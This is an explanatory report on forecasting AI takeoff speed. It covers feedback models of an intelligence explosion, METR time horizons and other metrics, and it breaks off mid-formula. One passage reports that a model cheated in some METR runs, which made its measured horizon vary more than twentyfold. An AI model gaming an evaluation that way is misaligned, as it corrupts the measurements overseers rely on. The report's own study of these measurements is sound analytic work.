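# Trend Extrapolation and Mechanistic Models as Evidence about AI Takeoff Speed

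## What takeoff speed is, and the two ways of forecasting it

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that have a large but partial effect on the world to systems that match and then surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one specified high level of capability or impact to a much higher one. It matters because it affects how much time people have to prepare. A government that needs five years to pass a law and set up a regulator could do so during a ten-year takeoff but not a one-year takeoff.

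Takeoff speed differs from a timeline, which is the date at which a stated capability arrives. A forecaster who expects human-level AI as late as 2045 may expect vastly superhuman AI only a few months later, while one who expects human-level AI in 2028 may expect fifteen years of gradual improvement after it. Tom Davidson estimated both timeline and takeoff speed in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, his 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, was 2043. His median for the length of the takeoff leading up to it was about three years. The two are linked in his model. If AGI turns out to be easy to train, it arrives sooner and the takeoff is also faster.

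### Choosing the end points

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, though "slow" is relative, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year.

Statisticians already measure world output, but it can be a misleading measure of takeoff speed. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI may improve slowly as a technology and still make up too little of the economy to show in the total until late. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for 1% of world output and that part quadruples every year, while everything else grows 3% a year. Total output then grows 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third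 and 113% in the fourth. Output more than doubles in the fourth year, after growing by a factor of at most about 1.8 over any four-year period that ended before that year began. Christiano's test therefore classes this as a fast takeoff, although the doubling time of AI output stayed at six months throughout. Davidson points out the opposite distortion, that AI capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere delay the effect on output.

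Davidson defines takeoff speed without reference to output growth, as the number of years between the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point where it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who now does those tasks. He roughly estimates that AI at the starting point could do work worth $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion, about half of that pays for human labour, and AI could do a fifth of that labour. Davidson concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because a single success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% too high because the world might already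 have changed radically by then. The definition is hard to apply in practice because nobody regularly publishes estimates of the share of tasks that AI could automate.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, a period that starts about where Davidson's ends. Davidson's best guess was three years for his own period and less than a year for Bostrom's. Since the same forecaster using the same model can give two different takeoff speeds, neither figure means much without its start and end points.

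A third definition compares the pace of progress before and after takeoff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an "intelligence explosion" as an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The baseline is the progress of the last few years, which Chan and colleagues call rapid but largely steady. If progress became ten times faster, a year's worth at the old pace would take about five weeks. This definition doesn't require a survey of the economy, but it needs a unit of "advance" that keeps its meaning as systems change, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave a precise definition of the term to future work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" more strictly, to mean that AI capabilities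 go to infinity in finite time.

### Extending a curve and modelling its causes

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Chan and colleagues do this with the time horizons that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates for new models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, and the extended line reaches tasks of several months by mid-2028. To forecast with a mechanistic model, the forecaster writes equations for what causes progress, such as research labour, compute (computing power) and the help that AI gives to AI research, and calculates the path that follows from them.

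*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Ege Erdil, 2025) draws a similar division between extrapolating from past capabilities and reasoning from first principles about how hard a task is, for instance from the computing power of the human brain. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human level in the previous twenty years, extrapolated from their answers, and estimated that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in computer hardware and forecast human-level AI by 2029. Erdil concludes that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and that first principles work better for tasks it cannot yet do at all. His evidence is a short list of forecasts picked with hindsight, and much of it concerns *which*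 tasks AI would learn, so it bears only indirectly on how fast a measured quantity will grow.

The difference between the methods is easiest to see in two equations. Let A be some measure of how good AI is. The simplest trend is

dA/dt = gA

where dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising and g is a constant growth rate. The more A there is, the faster it rises, in exact proportion. This is exponential growth, and its doubling time never changes. A forecaster needs only one number, g, and can read it off past data without any view about what produces it.

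A simple model of feedback leads to

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

where c sets the overall pace and e measures how far the growth rate itself depends on A. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of cA^e. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is therefore multiplied by 2^e, and the next doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the last. With e at 0 the equation reduces to the first one. With e above 0 the doubling time shrinks, and with e below 0 it lengthens. The table starts every case with a first doubling of one year.

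| e | Each doubling, relative to the last | Years to 4× | Years to 16× | Years to 1,024× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 2.4 | 7.2 | 74.8 |
| 0 | the same | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 | half as long | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The four cases are within a year of one another after two doublings but differ by decades after ten, so it is hard to tell them apart using short records of past progress.

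Growth is superexponential when its doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows. In the last two rows it is also hyperbolic, which means that A reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation. That date is about 3.4 years from the start for e = 0.5 and two years for e = 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells an example that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which the researchers who design the next generation of computers are programs running on the current one. If the first doubling in computer speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third half a year, so the infinite series of doublings ends after four years.

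Superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so its doubling time keeps falling, yet it is finite on every date. Ord argues that real feedback among AI systems would more probably follow this pattern, because training and testing a successor takes some minimum time. Only a finite number of rounds can therefore fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A hyperbolic equation must stop describing the world by the date at which it reaches infinity, but it can still be the best simple description of a long period of growth before then.

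### Where the feedback comes from

The idea behind an exponent above 1 appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Chan and colleagues describe the modern version as a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and the larger workforce then builds better AI systems. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas factories take time to produce better chips.

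To quantify this loop, recent models mostly use A for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. On one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or about once every nine months.

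Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In Davidson's illustration, one arithmetic operation used for training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. If a company doubles both its physical compute and its algorithmic efficiency in a year, its effective compute quadruples. The concept makes the strong assumption that every new idea in AI is equivalent to having more compute with the old ideas. Davidson acknowledges that his framework leaves out new paradigms.

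Efficiency gains complete Good's loop in a way that can be calculated. Once AI systems can do the research, doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Whether this speeds up progress depends on whether the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists summarise this balance as the returns to research effort, and in the simplest models e is above 0 exactly when those returns are above 1. Ord adds a caution about the term "intelligence explosion", because a model of this kind describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves open how much more *intelligent* the systems become.

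### What the two methods share

In practice the methods overlap. Anyone who extrapolates a trend implicitly assumes that whatever drove it, such as rising investment, more researchers or a run of good ideas, will keep driving it at the same rate. If AI tools already speed up research, the recent data reflect that effect, so the extrapolation includes it even if no one has modelled it. Mechanistic models depend on past data just as much. Chan and colleagues take the parameters of their feedback equation from historical records of research effort and results, and they warn that compute was growing fast in the same period, which makes the effects of research effort and compute hard to separate. Kurzweil's forecast, which Erdil classes as a first-principles forecast, needed the hardware trend to produce a date.

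Good trend forecasts and good models therefore differ mainly in what they make explicit. Someone who extrapolates a trend has few numbers to get wrong but can easily forget the conditions under which the trend held. A modeller has to state those conditions and then estimate a value for each one, often from limited data.

Either method can forecast a fast or a slow takeoff, and even a smooth trend can be fast. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which take ten years at one doubling a year and two and a half years at one every three months. Both trends are straight lines on a logarithmic chart. The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is very steep. A fitted curve can also be superexponential without any model of its causes.

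Conversely, feedback does not imply a fast takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies feed back into their own improvement to some degree, and that the intelligence explosion Good thought would "unquestionably" happen need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input holds the loop back. If e is below 0, progress slows down despite the loop. Even a positive e determines only the shape of the curve, not how fast it rises. If the first doubling takes ten years and e is 0.1, the second takes 9.3 years and the equation reaches infinity only after about 150 years. Human history may be an example. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which gives a hyperbola with e near 1. For nearly all of that time, growth was too slow for anyone alive to notice.

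The outcome then depends on how strong the feedback is, and the evidence on that is still poor. In a research note on their paper for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and of compute for experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

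## Choosing the quantity to extrapolate

A forecaster who wants to extend a trend first has to decide what to measure. The candidates lie along a causal chain. AI companies use compute and research effort to train models with certain capabilities. People then use the models, which affects the pace of AI research, the companies' revenue and eventually gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Quantities at the start of this chain have well-defined units but reveal little about what AI can do. Those at the end matter to more people, but they respond late and have many causes besides AI.

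| Quantity | How to measure it | Unit | Where it stops being informative | Step still needed to reach a takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of chips × speed × running time | Arithmetic operations | No ceiling, though money, chips and power limit its growth | How much capability more compute buys |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Compute needed for a fixed level of performance, compared across years | Ratio to a base year | When current models are far above the fixed level | How much extra efficiency speeds up research |
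| Single benchmark | Share of problems solved | Percent | Near 0% and near 100% | Which work a given score allows AI to do |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Statistical fit across many benchmarks | Points on an arbitrary scale | When models solve nearly all of the hardest benchmarks | How much each point speeds up research |
| Time horizon | Success rate on tasks that people have also done | Minutes or hours of human work | Near the length of the longest tasks | The horizon at which AI can replace researchers |
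| Uplift | Surveys, experiments, comparisons of progress over time | Multiple of the pace without AI | When nobody works without AI any more | How uplift grows as capabilities grow |
| AI company revenue | Company accounts | Dollars a year | As it nears total world output | How much work the money stands for |
| GDP | National statistics | Inflation-adjusted dollars a year | No ceiling | How much of the growth AI causes, and how late |

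### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. An outsider can estimate it from the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed reached in practice and the length of the training run. Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. An operation is the same unit now as it was in 1960, so estimates from the whole period can be compared in one long series.

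Training compute doesn't measure how well a developer uses it, so a forecaster who tracks only compute can miss faster progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen faster since October 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

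Algorithmic efficiency fills part of the gap, but it is hard to measure. The 700-fold saving that Cunningham and colleagues cite is for matching GPT-2, which is far less capable than the models people want now. They note that a fuller account would cover performance on practical tasks and allow for savings that depend on the size of the training run. They also list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in the field. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that existing estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows differ by a factor of ten.

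### Single benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. It measures capability directly, but only over a limited range. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems published by the institute Epoch AI. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set in between. Further progress in mathematics will hardly show on this benchmark, so a forecaster would be wrong to conclude from flat scores near 100% that AI had stopped improving.

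Scores also depend on the test conditions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the puzzles) and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Two forecasters using different scores could disagree about whether the benchmark still had room to measure further progress.

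Even in the middle of the range, equal increases in score don't necessarily mean equal increases in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, contrasts an autopilot, whose value may lie almost entirely in eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors, with an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs, which might be transformative at any success rate above zero. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but much weaker evidence of how much better it is.

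### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Epoch AI built the ECI to put models on one scale even when no single benchmark gives a useful score for all of them. This is feasible because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. The index rests on the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models close to its own level. The function σ, a logistic curve, turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. With α at 1, a model two units above that level scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so the two are three units apart.

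Epoch estimates C for every model, and D and α for every benchmark, from the scores alone, by finding the values that together best reproduce them. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models and benchmarks link them. Epoch then shifts and stretches the scale to get convenient numbers. GPT-5's score on the index went from 2.7 to 150 purely because of this rescaling, so it makes no sense to say that a model with a score of 150 is twice as capable as one with 75.

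The index has no maximum, but it becomes less reliable when models score near the maximum on its benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark has 43 problems and α is 1. A model that goes from 21 right answers to 22 rises by 0.09 units, while one that goes from 41 to 42 rises by 0.72. One lucky answer near the top therefore counts for almost eight times as much as one in the middle. Epoch has to keep adding harder benchmarks, and its choice of which to add affects the trend.

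Lewis thinks this effect could be large. The index uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the newest models' strengths, and they separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Steady progress could therefore look like an acceleration. Lewis concedes that the evidence for this is far from conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

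### How METR estimates a time horizon

The time horizon expresses difficulty in human working time instead of arbitrary points. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for METR, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes about eight hours.

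The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and recorded more than 800 attempts. For most tasks, the length t is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. When they had no usable human times, they estimated the length. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a run counted as a success if it reached a threshold based on human performance.

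Finally, they fitted a logistic curve for each model:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives 50%, which is why h is the *50%* time horizon. Suppose h is one hour and β is 0.6 for each doubling of task length. The curve predicts 65% success on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. Success reaches 80% only for tasks of about 12 minutes. That gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

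A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works, and AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and always failed on another third.

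Task length is also measured by how long the work takes a newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and AI performance was consistent with the contractors' times. On that evidence, a task that takes a contractor eight hours might take an experienced maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them at a similar rate.

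In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. A constant gap would delay the date at which AI reaches a given level of usefulness without changing the growth rate. A growing gap is a more serious problem for extrapolation because it means real usefulness is growing more slowly than benchmark horizons.

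Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less than they affect individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertain times and failed human attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which could also distort the trend.

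Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend became steeper although neither model had changed. METR still considers the new suite an improvement, partly because it has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. However, people had completed only five of those 31, and the lengths of the rest are estimates.

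### When the tasks run out

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail at many of them. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches a 50% success rate beyond the data, and small changes in a few runs can move that point a long way. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

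The clearest example came in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated in some runs, and METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how it scored those runs. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

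In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR also reports in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that are more open-ended and much longer, and some capabilities remain on an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

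Longer tasks therefore solve only part of the problem. They raise the ceiling for work that a computer can check, but AI research also involves deciding what is worth trying, and forecasters cannot assume that the two abilities grow together.

### Why the scale changes the shape of the trend

The ECI rises in a nearly straight line, while the time horizon in hours climbs ever more steeply. Lewis argues that the two are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. Their equations have the same form, except that METR's has the logarithm of the horizon where Epoch's has capability. A steady rise in the ECI therefore corresponds to a steady rise in the *logarithm* of the horizon, so the horizon itself grows exponentially. On METR's suite, completing another 6% of the tasks corresponds to about one doubling of a model's horizon.

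The scale determines which advance looks larger. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The second step is nearly three times as large as the first in minutes, but less than half as large in doublings.

No measurement can show which is right, because capability has no standard unit like the metre or the kilogram. Lewis gives a reason not to take the hours literally. METR's corrected figures give Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the exponential may come from people, since the time they need seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. But he grants that employers pay for labour by the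 hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful.

Even on a logarithmic scale, equal increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

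Calling growth "exponential" or "accelerating" is meaningful only if the forecaster names the scale. Suppose a horizon h doubles every year. Then log h rises by a fixed amount each year and takes longer and longer to double, while 2^h grows superexponentially, even though all three quantities rank the models in the same order.

Some definitions of takeoff speed, such as Davidson's, measure the time between two stated levels. Once AI has passed both levels, that time is the same on any scale, but a forecast made beforehand still depends on the scale. If a time horizon was two hours last year and is four hours now, a straight line in hours gives 14 hours in five years, and a straight line in doublings gives 128. METR prefers the line in doublings because it fits the record since 2019 much better. That is a sound practical reason to extrapolate doublings, but it doesn't show that each doubling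 is an equal increase in capability.

Mechanistic models can avoid this choice. Tadepalli writes that the level of AI technology "has no natural units", so he works with ratios in which the scale of that level cancels out. One such ratio is the number of times the research output of a fixed stock of chips doubles when total research effort doubles.

### Uplift, revenue and GDP

Uplift is the candidate most directly connected to feedback in AI research. An uplift of 2 means that researchers with AI make as much progress in one year as they would have made in two years without it. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same company without AI. Surveys are a poor substitute, since people who finish their own tasks much faster may then have to wait for experiments to run. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model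 said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company's benchmark index was rising only 1.9 times as fast as before. Outsiders also struggle to check such figures. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

Revenue is easier to observe and much harder to dismiss as an artefact of test design. Customers pay for AI that can handle messy work, so revenue reflects some of what benchmarks miss. It also reflects prices, competition and the supply of chips. If AI does a $100 job for $1, only the $1 counts as revenue. A revenue trend also has a ceiling. An industry that took in $20 billion a year and quadrupled its revenue annually would pass the $100 trillion of world output in just over six years, so either growth slows before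 then or AI takes over most of the economy.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP is a poor measure of both. He says people want timelines mainly to know how long they have left to reduce the risks from AI. That depends on when the point of no return comes, after which it is too late to change the outcome, and this could happen before economic growth speeds up at all. For example, AI that was good enough at research or persuasion could give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage before it had spread through the economy. He also says people care about takeoff speed because they want to know whether smaller accidents will give warning, how many rival projects there will be and how well the world will understand the danger. Kokotajlo thinks these depend only loosely on GDP, so a takeoff that looks slow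 in the growth statistics could still give little warning.

Recent events support part of his argument. According to The Indian Express, the models behind the faster progress at Anthropic were unreleased. Customers could not buy them, so their effect on research would not have shown up directly in revenue or GDP.

The best argument for economic measures starts from the problem of choosing a scale. Lewis suggests that money may be the least bad measure of AI capability. Prices let people compare very different kinds of work, and GDP covers all paid work, with records that go back decades. GDP also reflects the obstacles that benchmarks leave out, such as regulation and slow adoption, so if world output doubled within a year, few people would dispute that something enormous had happened. Christiano expects output to give warning before AI can transform the world, because he expects slightly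 weaker AI to come first and to be valuable enough for companies to deploy widely.

The disagreement is therefore about deployment. GDP will give some warning if companies sell each generation of AI before they build the next, but it may give none if the strongest systems stay inside the companies and work on their own successors. GDP is the right quantity to predict when forecasting economic disruption, but it responds too late to be the main measure for forecasting how fast AI research will speed up.

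### Criteria for choosing

The first criterion for choosing a quantity is how closely it relates to AI research, because the feedback would begin there. Uplift is the most closely related, and the time horizon is fairly close because METR's tasks come largely from software and machine learning. Training compute is an important cause of progress, but it doesn't measure whether AI can do the research.

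The quantity also needs room to grow throughout the forecast period. If a time horizon doubles every four months and the task suite can measure horizons up to four times the current one, METR will need new tasks in eight months. Measurements also have to be comparable over time, so the tasks, harness and rules on cheating must stay the same, or old models must be re-tested whenever these change. METR re-tested only 14 of 33 models when it enlarged its suite in January.

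Lastly, the series must be long enough to show how much its pace normally changes. Compute and GDP have decades of data. Time-horizon data go back only to 2019, and the evidence on uplift is little more than scattered surveys and a few case studies.

For forecasts of AI research, the time horizon is the best compromise for horizons up to about 16 hours. Forecasters who use it should state the version of the task suite, the success rate and the treatment of cheating, since each can change the result. The ECI is a useful second measure when horizons can no longer be measured reliably. However, agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they use nearly the same equation and both are weighted towards tasks that a computer can mark. Uplift or revenue would be a more independent check.

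## Fitting a trend and extending it

A forecaster who has settled on the time horizon still has to turn a scatter of measurements into one growth rate. The usual procedure starts with the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, because the aim is to find how fast the best available AI improves. For each one, the forecaster takes the release date t, counted in days, and the base-2 logarithm of the horizon h. On that scale every doubling is one step up, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. The next step is to fit a straight line:

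log₂ h = a + bt

Here a sets the height of the line and b is the number of doublings per day. Least squares, the standard fitting method, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The doubling time is 1/b, so a slope of 0.0076 doublings per day means a doubling time of about 131 days.

Joining the first and last points is quicker than fitting a line to all of them, but less reliable. In the figures METR published in January 2026, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one about every 150 days. METR's line through all the leading models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days. The two-point estimate ignores the models in between, and an error in either point directly affects the result.

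Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon assumes exponential growth. METR also tried a hyperbola on the models released up to March 2025, and like the straight line in hours, it fitted much worse than the exponential. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. Growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing, and until it does, tiny changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. The next section covers curves whose doubling time shrinks.

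### Why the window changes the answer

The forecaster also has to decide how far back the data should go. METR's January table gives these doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR calculated them:

| Models released since | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

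The original paper by Kwa and colleagues put the figure since 2019 at 207 days. METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the 196-day figure in the right-hand column is based partly on old measurements.

The windows give different growth rates because growth was uneven. On the new suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, which is half a doubling in 14 months. Over the next 18 months it rose to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is six doublings, or one every three months. Starting the window in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out most of the slow stretch, so the fitted growth is faster.

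Which window is better depends on why growth sped up. The faster growth coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, could do 40-minute tasks when it came out in December 2024. If reasoning was a one-time gain, extending the slope since 2024 will overestimate future growth, but if developers can keep scaling the method, extending the slope since 2019 will underestimate it.

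The measuring scale may also partly explain the faster growth since 2024. Of the six doublings from 5 minutes to 320, about the first two and a half fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that Fithian found easy for AI to cross. The doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025 to Opus 4.5's 320 in November was about 113 days, longer than the 89 days that METR gets from the whole period since 2024. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the slow growth of 2023 was also in the easy range.

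Very short windows are even less reliable. After METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models in February 2026, the blog *AGI Progress Journal* calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days for the preceding six months. That fit depends heavily on Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, nearly the four that the blog's trend implies for the whole six months. The same new data shortened the doubling time since 2023 only from 131 days to 123.

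Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic reported a doubling "roughly every four months". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, estimated 4 to 4.5 months that year. METR's November update implies about 3.6 months, or 110 days, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. These estimates draw largely on METR's measurements, so their agreement is weak confirmation. A doubling time of 110 to 130 days is still a reasonable central estimate for benchmark tasks, with 196 days as the slow alternative and 89 as the fast one.

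### What the March 2026 correction changed

In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the logistic curves behind the horizons. Its software had been looking for the curve that maximised

10 × (how well the curve fits the results) − β²

The second term penalizes β, the steepness of the curve, and it made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length and overstates the model's horizon. For weak models, the shallower curve tended to understate the horizon.

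The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the January table slightly exaggerates the speed of progress. METR's account of the correction includes no new doubling times, but the effect can be roughly estimated from Opus 4.5, whose horizon fell from 320 minutes to 293, or 0.13 doublings. There were six doublings between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, so the drop lengthens the doubling time over that period by about 2%. Even a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

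Other choices that METR examined at the same time matter more. If METR had used only its private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would have been 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours. METR's estimates of task length are also noisy. About a fifth are probably wrong by more than a factor of four, and the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose length METR overestimated. Correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR stresses how uncertain that is. The horizons of models before Opus 4.5 would hardly change. The error would therefore make the trend look too steep at its newest end, where most of the apparent acceleration of early 2026 lies.

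An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the slope of the trend, but it does shift the projected dates. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error in human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the projected date of any milestone about five months earlier or later.

### Extending the line

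With a starting horizon h₀ and a doubling time T, the wait until the horizon reaches some target is

T × log₂(target / h₀)

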